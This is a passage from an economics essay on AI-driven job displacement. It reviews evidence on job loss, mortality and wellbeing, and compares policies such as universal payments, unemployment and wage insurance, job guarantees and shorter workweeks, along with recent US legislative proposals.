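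Some people's jobs give them little sense of purpose. Stevenson cites research in which lower-income workers gained a sense of purpose when they retired, and Chan and colleagues report the same for people leaving physically demanding jobs with little autonomy. On average, though, retirement slightly reduces people's sense of purpose. It also appears to speed up the decline of memory and other mental abilities, which few people are likely to consider when they decide to retire. A fully voluntary exit can therefore still do some harm that the person did not expect.

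### Job loss and early death

Evidence on deaths does not depend on how people interpret survey questions. *Effect of Job Loss Due to Plant Closure on Mortality and Hospitalisation* (Browning and Heinesen, 2011) covers 33,070 Danish men who lost steady, full-time jobs when their workplaces closed between 1986 and 2002. It compares them with a much larger group at workplaces that were not shrinking, weighted to match them in age, earnings, industry, past hospital stays and many other characteristics. Studying closures is more reliable than studying individual dismissals because a closure does not single out workers who are already ill.

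In the year of the closure, 0.363% of the displaced men died, compared with 0.197% of the others. That is an increase of 84%, or about 17 extra deaths per 10,000 men. The risk was 36% higher over the first four years and 10% higher over 20 years. Deaths from heart disease, suicide, traffic accidents and alcohol rose, but deaths from cancer did not rise significantly.

Chan and colleagues cite the published 2012 version, whose figures differ slightly from the working paper's: the risk of death was 79% higher in the first year and 11% higher after 20 years. The long-run figure is easy to misread, because the working paper's equivalent, 10%, covers all deaths over the 20 years, including the early peak. In years 16 to 20 alone, the displaced men's yearly risk was about 7% higher.

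*Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009) found that death rates among long-serving male workers in Pennsylvania were 50–100% higher in the year after displacement. Their yearly risk of death was still 10–15% higher 20 years later. If the increase lasted for life, a man displaced at 40 would die 1.0 to 1.5 years earlier on average.

This loss would cancel most or all of the apparent 15% gain in the Jones–Klenow calculation for a worker who lost his job and half his consumption. In their appendix, Jones and Klenow value the remaining life of a 40-year-old American at about 170 years of consumption. If he has 40 years left, each is worth a little over four years of consumption. Dying 1.0 to 1.5 years early is then about as bad as consuming 11–16% less every year, if we ignore discounting.

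Job loss also harms people who kept their own jobs. *In Sickness and in Health* (Gathmann, Huttunen and colleagues, 2020) found 115 extra deaths over two decades for every 10,000 men displaced, about 46 of them among the men's partners.

Many of the displaced men presumably found other work, so these studies measure the effect of losing a job rather than of living without one. They also include no comparable group of men who left by choice. They do show that the harm from displacement is not limited to how people describe their lives.

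### When paid work helps more than the same amount of cash

If a job does people good beyond the pay, replacing the pay will not fully compensate them for losing it. Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, tested this among 745 Rohingya refugees in camps in Bangladesh, where they could not legally hold formal jobs. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups:

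- One group received a job for two months. On about three days a week, they walked through their part of the camp and counted what their neighbors were doing, which took around two and a half hours a day.
- Another group received the same amount of money without the job.
- The control group received only a small fee for answering the weekly survey.

The job raised wellbeing by 0.21 units compared with the control group, on an index that combined depression, stress, life satisfaction, self-worth and similar measures. The cash raised wellbeing by 0.06 units, too little to distinguish from zero. People with the job were also 10 percentage points less likely to be depressed, felt physically ill less often and did better on memory and arithmetic tests.

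After eight weeks, 69% of participants were willing to work another week for nothing. Of these, 77% would choose the unpaid work over an easy activity that paid about $2.50, roughly the average participant's savings at the start. Their reservation wage for this job was therefore below zero. For people like them, valuing unwanted free time at zero would still understate the loss from having no work.

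Hussam and colleagues could not establish why the job helped, but the best-supported explanation is that it made people feel more valuable to their families. They found little evidence that companionship or serving the community mattered. An earlier version of the paper (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2021) reports that the benefits were concentrated among men.

The result probably does not carry over directly to workers displaced by AI in rich countries. Only 11% of the refugees had worked in the previous month, and they spent about eight hours a day on activities like napping or sitting idle. The job was also short, sociable and undemanding. A laid-off accountant has more to do with her time, and the only job available to her may be exhausting. Still, the experiment shows that people with very little money can gain more from work than from cash, and that they recognize this. It may also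 help explain why most lottery winners keep working.

### Does choice itself make the difference?

Chan and colleagues conclude that agency and choice are major reasons why retirees do well and unemployed people do badly. The comparison offers some support for this, but the groups differ in several other ways that could explain the result.

Poor health is a common reason for forced retirement, and it makes people less satisfied whether or not they work. Studies adjust for health, but no survey measures it completely. A depressed person may also be more likely to describe her retirement as forced.

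Voluntary retirees usually have enough money to live on, while many displaced workers do not. In a study of unemployed Australians, financial strain was the strongest predictor of wellbeing, although status, daily structure and shared purpose also mattered. When plants closed, depression rose almost four times as much among American workers as among Europeans, who have stronger safety nets. Wealth protected against depression among the Americans but made no clear difference in Europe. Money is not the whole explanation, since the Danish men died at higher rates despite Denmark's generous welfare state.

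Selection could produce a gap between voluntary leavers and displaced workers even if choosing had no value in itself, because the people who choose to leave are those whom leaving suits. Suppose a firm has ten employees. Three would gain one point of life satisfaction by leaving work, and seven would lose one point. If they can choose, only the three leave, and they gain one point each. If the firm closes, all ten leave and lose 0.4 points on average. Voluntary leavers then do 1.4 points better than displaced workers.

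Social norms also affect how people feel about being out of work, and these norms can change while the reason for leaving stays the same. Unemployed people can become happier when they reach retirement age, and in one European study their depression fell by 23%, although their original job loss was no more voluntary. Perhaps they no longer felt that they ought to be working, or had stopped wanting to.

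A British study found that unemployment lowers people's well-being less when their partner or many people in their region are also out of work. But Browning and Heinesen found that job loss raised mortality more where local unemployment was high. Being unemployed alongside others may reduce the shame, while scarce jobs make the other consequences worse. If AI displaced many people at once, surveys could show them adjusting well even as their health deteriorated.

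Isolating the effect of choice would take a different experiment. Researchers could guarantee everyone the same income and ask whether they would prefer to work. They would then give half the participants what they asked for and assign the rest to work or leisure by lottery. If choice matters in itself, people who happened to get what they wanted by lottery should be less happy than people who wanted the same thing and knew they got it because they chose it.

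Until someone runs such a test, whether an exit was voluntary is better evidence of who gained from leaving than of why they gained.

### Which measures to report together

An analyst should report the equivalent variation, spending and life satisfaction for the same people, starting before they knew their jobs were at risk and continuing for at least a year after they left. Comparing them with similar people who stayed in work would help separate the effect of leaving from other changes.

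Daily mood should be reported too, but it should not determine whether people are judged better or worse off, because it can stay level after a serious loss. Deaths are too rare for a quick judgment. Only 120 of the 33,070 displaced Danish men died in the first year, when about 65 deaths would have been expected. Hospital stays, sick leave and symptoms of depression can show harm sooner.

| Equivalent variation | Spending a year later | Life satisfaction | Most likely meaning |
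|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | Similar to that of planned retirees | Steady or higher | The exit was good for the person, whether or not they chose it |
| Gain | Similar to that of planned retirees | Lower | Money has replaced the pay but not the status, routine or purpose of the job, or the person's health has worsened |
| Loss | Similar to that of planned retirees | Lower | Savings or relatives are hiding the financial loss for now |
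| Loss | Much lower | Lower | Displacement has caused hardship |
| Loss | Much lower | Steady or higher | The person has adapted, or the job was worse than its pay suggested; ask whether they would take it back |

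## Policies that make leaving work a choice

People can choose whether to work only if they can get a job worth having and would have enough to live on if they turned it down. Most policies proposed for AI improve only one of these options. Many also change what the employment figures mean, because a benefit can move people from one statistical category to another even when demand for their labor hasn't changed.

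The woman in the earlier examples starts with $1,000 a month of unearned income and a job that pays $3,000. Together, these are worth as much to her as $2,000 a month without work. The table shows how six policies would affect her if the job continued, if its pay fell to $900, or if it disappeared and nobody else was hiring. Each figure is the monthly income without work that would leave her equally well off, ignoring the taxes that fund the policy.

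| Policy | Job still pays $3,000 | Pay falls to $900 | No ordinary job available |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2,000, works | $1,000, does not work | $1,000 |
| $1,500 a month for everyone | $2,750, works | $2,500, does not work | $2,500 |
| $1,500 a month only for people with a job | $2,750, works | $1,700, works | $1,000 |
| $1,500 a month only for people without a job | $2,500, quits | $2,500, does not work | $2,500 |
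| Unemployment insurance of $1,500 a month after a layoff | $2,000, works | $2,500 if dismissed, $1,000 if she resigns | $2,500 |
| Wage insurance covering half of lost pay | $2,000, works | $1,475, works | $1,000 |
| Guaranteed job paying $1,500 a month | $2,000, works | $1,250, takes the guaranteed job | $1,250, takes the guaranteed job |

Only the payment to everyone leaves her better off than before in all three situations without leading her to quit a job she would otherwise keep. It is the most expensive policy because it also goes to people who have lost nothing.

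### A million dollars a year, with and without conditions

Chandar compares a government that pays everyone a million dollars a year with one that pays the same sum only to people who work 40 hours a week. These are thought experiments, since the universal payment would cost more than eight times current US output, but they show how much the decision to leave work depends on the conditions attached to a payment.

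A million dollars a year is about $83,000 a month. If everyone receives it, the woman quits and has about $84,000 a month. If only people who work receive it, she keeps her job and is as well off as she would be with about $44,000 a month and no job. Either policy makes her far richer, but employment falls when everyone receives the money and rises when only workers do.

The condition also makes employment useless as evidence of demand for labor. She would now pay an employer up to $82,000 a month to keep her job. Firms with no use for human labor could sell positions, and nearly everyone would appear to be employed. Anyone who could not get a position would receive neither the million nor the wage.

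Chandar likens the conditional payment to an extreme version of the Earned Income Tax Credit, which tops up the earnings of low-paid Americans. The condition is easier to defend at the credit's modest scale. The credit helps people whose pay has fallen and encourages them to stay in work that may do them good in ways they underestimate. But it can't help people nobody will hire, so a government that expected AI to cause job rationing would need another policy for them.

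### Income and capital for everyone

A government can provide unconditional income through regular payments or by giving people shares. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed the second approach, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Under his American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would pay a single tax of 50%, and the public would own shares in them.

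A fund that owns shares in three companies is unlikely to support many people without work any time soon. Paying 275 million adults $12,000 each would cost $3.3 trillion a year. At a 4% return, the fund would need assets of about $82 trillion, so if it owned half of each company, the three together would have to be worth about $165 trillion. All the shares and funds that American households held outside pensions and retirement accounts in late 2025 were worth about $56 trillion. A smaller fund could still cushion a loss, and it would give people without savings a share of any later gains.

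Chan and colleagues consider purely material policies, such as a universal basic income, valuable but highly insufficient. Money does not replace the status, routine and purpose of a job, and people who depend on a government for income can lose the power to object to what it does. Individually owned shares would make that loss of power less likely, provided a later government could not easily take them back.

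The first objection is a reason to add something to the income rather than to withhold it. Chan and colleagues cite studies of older adults in which volunteering one hour a week was associated with benefits, with little further gain beyond two hours. Volunteers may have been healthier and more sociable to begin with, but the studies suggest that people can replace some of a job's benefits in fewer than 40 hours a week.

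A universal payment makes a fall in employment harder to interpret. By the earlier lottery estimates, $20,000 a year for life could lower employment by anywhere from 7 to 16 percentage points, so a large amount of displacement could go unnoticed. A government could solve much of this problem by choosing at random who gets the payment first. Suppose it starts paying a random half of adults a year before the rest, and employment falls by five points in the first half and two in the second. AI affects both halves equally, so the payment accounts for about three points of the first half's fall, and something else accounts for the other two. The estimate would be rough, because people still waiting for the money might quit early, and recipients' spending could create jobs for everyone.

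### Insurance against lost jobs and lower pay

Unemployment insurance makes life without work easier for people who have lost a job, but usually only for a limited time. American states run their own systems, so the amount and duration of benefits vary. Senator Ron Wyden's Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act would set federal minimum standards and cover more kinds of workers. Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, reports that benefits under the bill could last 52 weeks when the unemployment rate reaches 8.5%, compared with up to 26 weeks now.

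Critics of generous benefits point out that they raise the reservation wage. If the woman received $1,500 a month in benefits and would lose them on taking a job, she would turn down any job that paid less than $4,000, including her old one. That is a problem if employers have vacancies they cannot fill. But if there are more applicants than jobs, an applicant who turns one down mostly leaves it to somebody else. Chan and colleagues also cite research comparing American states, which found that more generous benefits reduced the effect of unemployment on suicide risk and self-reported health.

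Benefits that require people to look for work make displacement easier to see, because recipients are still counted as unemployed rather than as out of the labor force. But extending the benefits can raise the unemployment rate even if employers cut no more jobs, so comparing rates before and after an extension requires adjusting for it. Eligibility rules also give people a reason to prefer being laid off to resigning. A worker who resigns after a pay cut may have to prove that the cut was large enough to justify quitting.

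Wage insurance helps people who find new work at lower pay. If it covers half the difference, a bookkeeper whose pay falls from $25 an hour to $12 receives another $6.50. The new job is then worth $18.50 an hour, more than her reservation wage of $15, so she takes it.

The United States has offered wage insurance to workers aged 50 and over who lost their jobs to foreign trade. It covered half of their lost pay, up to $10,000 over two years. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compared people just above and just below the age limit. Eligible workers returned to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years, and the researchers estimate that the program paid for itself.

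That success depended on other jobs being available. Wage insurance also delays the appearance of a loss in the employment rate, though pay records would show it from the start. When the bookkeeper's two years of insurance run out, her job pays only $12 again and she may quit, long after AI reduced the demand for her work.

### Job loss recorded as disability or retirement

Benefits paid only to people without jobs give workers two reasons to quit. The money would make it easier to live without a wage, and they can't receive it while they work. In the table, the woman keeps her $3,000 job if everyone receives $1,500, but quits if only people without jobs receive it. Disability benefits and some early pensions work in roughly this way, so they can lead people to quit as well as support those who have lost their jobs.

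Autor and Duggan (2003), in *The Rise in the Disability Rolls and the Decline in Unemployment*, studied the growth of American disability insurance after Congress made it easier to qualify in 1984. By 2001 the share of working-age adults receiving benefits had risen by 60%, and 5.3 million people were receiving them, although Americans' health was improving. Easier access, benefits that had grown relative to low wages, and weaker demand for less skilled workers together doubled the rate at which high school dropouts left the labor force after losing a job.

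Autor and Duggan estimate that this lowered the measured unemployment rate by half a percentage point, or roughly 700,000 people at the time. Without finding work, those people had moved from a category economists watch for signs of weak demand to one that usually suggests poor health.

People who claim disability benefits after losing a job may have a real disability. Someone with a bad back may manage a desk job for years and be unable to do any of the jobs left after it disappears. Tightening the eligibility rules would move such people back into the unemployment figures, or leave them with no income, without creating work they could do. A better reform would let recipients try a job without permanently losing their benefits. The government could also ask new applicants whether they had recently lost a job and whether they would take it back.

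Early retirement can hide displacement in the same way. A spike in new pension or disability claims soon after layoffs in the same occupation suggests that some of the claimants did not choose to leave work.

### The job guarantee in Marienthal

A job guarantee improves the option of working and tests whether people without jobs want jobs. The best-known experiment in a rich country took place in Gramatneusiedl, an Austrian municipality that includes the former factory settlement of Marienthal. The sociologist Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied mass unemployment there in the early 1930s, after the factory closed.

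Kasy and Lehner (*Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, 2025) helped the regional employment service design and evaluate the program, which ran from October 2020 to March 2024. Every resident who had been out of work for at least nine months could take a job after about eight weeks of training. Some participants took subsidized jobs with ordinary employers, but most worked for a new social enterprise that renovated furniture, maintained gardens and helped elderly residents. The program adapted jobs to people's health and offered part-time work to those who needed it.

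Austrians who refuse a suitable job can normally lose their unemployment benefits. The program removed that penalty for its own jobs, although the training remained compulsory. Kasy and Lehner report that nobody who was offered a job after the training turned it down. The jobs paid the minimum set by collective agreements, about €1,500 a month, while the average wage in the municipality was €3,308.

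Such strong take-up suggests that most of these people were out of work because they had no acceptable offer. It does not show that all of them wanted to work. Of the 112 people who became eligible, 80 found a job through the program or outside it, and 32 did not.

Kasy and Lehner matched the first 62 participants in pairs and randomly chose one of each pair to start four months early. In February 2021, the early group had incomes €392 a month higher than those still waiting. The early start led to extra employment for only about half the group, so income rose about twice as much for those who gained work. The early group also reported more activity, more social recognition and less financial strain, but no clear improvement in physical health. UKRI's *Helping long-term unemployed people back into work* adds that participants felt more in control of their lives.

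Over the whole program, the researchers compared participants with similar people in other towns.

| Average days per person over three and a half years | Participants | Similar people elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| In subsidized work | 556 | 38 |
| In unsubsidized work | 198 | 169 |
| Self-employed | 17 | 8 |
| Registered as unemployed | 275 | 717 |
| Outside the labor force | 201 | 314 |

The last row matters most for telling choice from displacement. Participants spent 113 fewer days outside the labor force, so some people who would otherwise have seemed to leave voluntarily were willing to work when a suitable job was available. Towns were not assigned at random, but the researchers adjusted for age, education, health and earlier unemployment.

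A job guarantee can also make employment figures misleading. Participants spent nearly three quarters of their employed days in subsidized work. If a whole country adopted such a guarantee, employment could stay high even after private demand for labor had collapsed. Statisticians should therefore publish employment figures with and without guaranteed jobs.

### Cost, displacement and a larger trial

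Kasy and Lehner found no sign that the job guarantee in Gramatneusiedl simply shifted the problem by taking customers from private firms or by encouraging people to wait for a guaranteed job instead of searching. People there who had recently lost jobs found new ones faster than in the comparison towns. But evidence from one small municipality is not conclusive. Total unemployment fell by about a percentage point relative to a weighted average of similar towns, and about 30% of the towns used as a check had results at least that favorable without any program.

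The cost is easier to estimate. INET Oxford forecast early on that it would be €29,841 per person per year. Kasy and Lehner later found that total spending on labor market programs and benefits averaged €1,092 a month per eligible person, compared with €850 in the other towns. The €1,092 isn't directly comparable with the forecast because it covers everyone eligible, including people who had moved on to ordinary jobs, and is net of the social enterprise's revenue. Up to the end of 2022, the extra spending was €388 a month and participants' incomes were €390 higher.

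*Reintegrating Older Long-Term Unemployed Workers* (Ahammer, Halla and colleagues, 2025) studied a much larger Austrian program. From mid-2017 the government offered fully subsidized jobs, lasting up to two years, to long-term unemployed people aged 50 and over. A new government suspended the program after six months but honored approved applications, so the study could compare people just old enough to qualify with people slightly too young.

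Two years after the subsidies ended, participation had raised the chance of having a regular, unsubsidized job by 43 percentage points. Participants and their spouses were also less likely to have retired early. Without the program, some people would therefore have retired early because they had no job. The government recovered about 68% of the cost within four years. Subsidies lasting longer than about 16 months did not increase employment further.

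These results may not carry over to a severe AI shock. Participants kept working because ordinary employers were eventually willing to hire them, which might not happen if AI had reduced demand for workers across most occupations. A job guarantee would then have to be permanent and provide useful work that AI could not do better. The evidence on very large programs is also mixed. Ahammer and colleagues cite research finding that India's rural guarantee raised earnings but crowded out private jobs, while Kasy and Lehner cite a study that found no crowding out from a later reform.

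Whether refusing a guaranteed job indicates voluntary withdrawal from work depends on what the job pays. A former translator who earned €3,000 a month may turn down a guaranteed job at €1,500 and still want her old job back.

### Waiting for a government job in the Gulf

The Gulf states offered their citizens far more attractive public jobs, which were secure and well paid, with light workloads. According to Chan and colleagues, most of these states employed over 60% of the national labor force in the public sector in 2001, and the United Arab Emirates employed 90%. Public employees in Arab countries report being happier than private ones.

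Because these jobs were so much better than private ones, many young citizens preferred to stay unemployed until a post opened. Suppose a private job pays $18,000 a year and a public one $36,000, and a graduate who takes the private job loses her place in line. Waiting a year costs her $18,000. If she then gets the public job, she earns an extra $18,000 in each of the next nine years. Over the ten years, waiting earns her more on average if her chance of getting the public job is better than one in nine.

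Official statistics would count her as unemployed if she were looking for work, even though she could have a job tomorrow. In this case a high unemployment rate overstates displacement, whereas disability benefits make the rate understate it. Marienthal, by contrast, offered a job at the lowest legal wage to everyone eligible, so people had little reason to wait for one or to leave a better job to get it. An AI jobs program that paid generously but had limited places would recreate the Gulf's waiting lines.

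Chan and colleagues also use the Gulf to warn about dependence. After oil prices fell in the 2010s, governments tried to move citizens into private jobs, but people accustomed to public pay were reluctant to accept less. When governments cut subsidies on necessities, they often met public objections with repression. A temporary program carries less of this risk. Chan and colleagues cite a study of the Civilian Conservation Corps, which employed young American men during the Great Depression. Participation lengthened their lives by about a year and raised their lifetime earnings by 4.6%.

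### Shorter weeks, chosen and imposed

When demand for labor falls, governments and employers can also share the loss among all workers by cutting everyone's hours instead of dismissing some of them. Suppose a firm with 100 employees, each earning $1,000 a week, needs 20% less labor. It can dismiss 20 people, who then receive $500 a week in unemployment benefits, or cut everyone's week from five days to four. Under a work-sharing scheme, each employee earns $800 and receives a fifth of the usual benefit, $100, for a total of $900. The government pays $10,000 a week either way, but 100 people lose 10% of their income instead of 20 people losing half.

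Work sharing suits temporary slumps, when firms will soon need their staff full-time again. If AI has permanently reduced the need for an occupation, subsidizing shorter hours can keep people in it when they would do better to retrain. A time limit on the subsidy reduces this problem, as long as they have other jobs to move to.

The best evidence on shorter weeks comes from a trial in which workers kept their full pay. In *Work Time Reduction via a 4-Day Workweek Finds Improvements in Workers' Well-Being*, Wen Fan, Juliet Schor and colleagues (2025) followed 2,896 employees at 141 organizations in six countries. The organizations spent several weeks cutting unnecessary meetings and other wasted time, then tried a four-day week for six months. Burnout fell, and job satisfaction and mental and physical health improved, while employees at 12 comparison companies showed no such changes. People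 whose hours fell most tended to gain most, partly because they slept better and were less tired.

The organizations volunteered, and the employees rated their own health, so the benefits may be smaller elsewhere. More importantly for AI, nobody gave up any pay. Working four days for five days' pay is a 25% hourly raise, so it is unsurprising that people liked it. The trial shows what could happen if firms shared AI's productivity gains as free time, but not how people would feel about losing a fifth of their pay because their employer needed them less.

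A legal limit on hours can constrain people even when it protects their pay. France cut its standard workweek from 39 to 35 hours, starting with larger firms in 2000. *Are the French Happy with the 35-Hour Workweek?* (Estevão and Sá, 2006) compared workers in large firms with those in small firms, where the cut came later. After the change, more people in large firms took second jobs or moved to small firms where they could work longer. Hourly labor costs rose, and firms replaced some workers with cheaper recruits. Total employment did not change significantly.

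Taking a second job is good evidence that someone did not want the shorter week. But it does not show that the law was a mistake for everyone, because some people may want shorter hours that they cannot get on their own, as with the ten-hour factory shifts of the nineteenth century.

A right to choose one's hours avoids much of this conflict. Since 2000, Dutch law has let many employees ask to shorten or lengthen their hours, and employers need a good reason to refuse. Small firms find these changes harder to accommodate, and some employees may fear that asking will hurt their careers. A record of the requests would also be useful evidence about AI's effect on work. More employees should ask for shorter hours at proportionally lower pay if people are growing rich enough to work less, and more should ask for longer hours if employers are cutting them against employees' will.

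### American proposals in 2025 and 2026

The proposals before American lawmakers mostly address displacement, and several would fund jobs or training by taxing AI companies. Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) describes a Work Protection Administration that would pay for jobs in housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care. Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026) proposes a federal trust fund for workers and communities. In *A Jobs Guarantee for the AI Era* (2026), Tom Steyer's campaign promises a well-paid job to every Californian affected by AI.

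| Proposal | Main provisions | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Workforce PREPARE Act | Track layoffs in which AI is a substantial factor; study rapid retraining | Introduced in the Senate with support from both parties |
| AI Workforce Training Act | Tax credit for 30% of a firm's AI training costs, up to $2,500 per employee a year | Proposed in the House by one member of each party |
| California job guarantee | Jobs funded by a tax on AI use, which voters would have to approve | Campaign plan, May 2026 |
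| American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act | Public shares in three AI companies | Proposed by Sanders |
| AI Tax and Work Protection Act | Public jobs funded by a tax on AI companies | Introduced August 6, 2026; referred to two House committees |
| Make AI Work for Americans Act | Job training, paid work that leads to a credential, and a stronger safety net | Introduced September 2026 |
| Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act | Longer and broader unemployment insurance | Introduced October 23, 2026 |

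The tax rate in Casar's bill would rise with unemployment. According to PolicyRisk, the bill measures unemployment with U-4, which also counts discouraged workers. The tax would start at 2% of the value of AI tokens (the units of text that models process) or 3% of certain transactions, and the rates would increase once U-4 passed 5%. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who supports the bill, argues that the tax would raise little if AI replaced few workers. That is only partly true, since AI companies could sell a great deal without displacing anyone.

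U-4 is a better trigger than the official unemployment rate, but like other measures based on recent job searches, it misses people who stopped looking more than a year ago. In July 2026 it was about 4.4%. If a million employed Americans had lost their jobs, looked for work and become discouraged, it would have been about 5.0%, while the official rate would have stayed at 4.1%. U-4 would have returned to 4.4% a year after they last looked, even though none of them had found a job. Unemployment would have to more than double to reach the 8.5% threshold in Wyden's bill.

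Policymakers could add a second trigger for extended unemployment benefits, based on the share of prime-age adults with a job, adjusted for changes in the population. It would respond to people who had stopped searching and to young people who had never been hired. It would also respond when people chose to stop working, but extending benefits by mistake in that case would cost little, because contented early retirees would not qualify for them.

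Limiting a guarantee to workers affected by AI raises a similar problem, because someone must decide whether AI caused each job loss, and even employers may not know. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* instead favors stronger support for people who lose a job for any reason. This costs more, but dismissed workers don't have to prove why they were let go. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* prefers targeted policies to sweeping ones because AI's effects will be uneven. Governments can reconcile the two approaches by targeting occupations or regions where jobs and pay are falling, whatever the cause.

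Casar's bill would also give the Bureau of Labor Statistics $20 million a year from 2027 to 2031 to study how AI affects work, including lower pay, shorter hours and more temporary jobs. PolicyRisk's summary of the bill does not mention wealth or reservation wages. If the Bureau used some of the money to ask about both, the answers could help show how many people had left work because they could afford to.
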